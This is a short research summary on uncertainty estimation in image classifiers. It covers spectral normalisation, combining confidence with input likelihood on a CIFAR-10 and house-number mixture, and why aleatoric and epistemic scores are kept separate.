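Wizgall and colleagues added spectral normalisation to several networks to help preserve distances between inputs. This improved the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that take their epistemic score from one network's features. It made no difference for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which rely on disagreement between predictions.

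Aldomà and colleagues would add a third score for how probable the image itself is under the training distribution. They tested the idea on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers, rejecting the images with the worst scores first. Accuracy on the remaining images was lowest when they used mutual information and higher when they used confidence. It was highest when they multiplied confidence by the image's true probability. But this was an idealised test, because a real system doesn't know that probability. They acknowledge that models which learn it from images sometimes assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

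Multiplying the two scores also hides the reason for a low result. A clear picture of something unfamiliar can get the same product as a familiar but ambiguous picture. Keeping the scores separate, as Deep Deterministic Uncertainty does, is more useful for deciding what to do. In unfamiliar fog or noise, a car's software could then treat the aleatoric score as unknown instead of taking a high value as a sign that the image is ambiguous.
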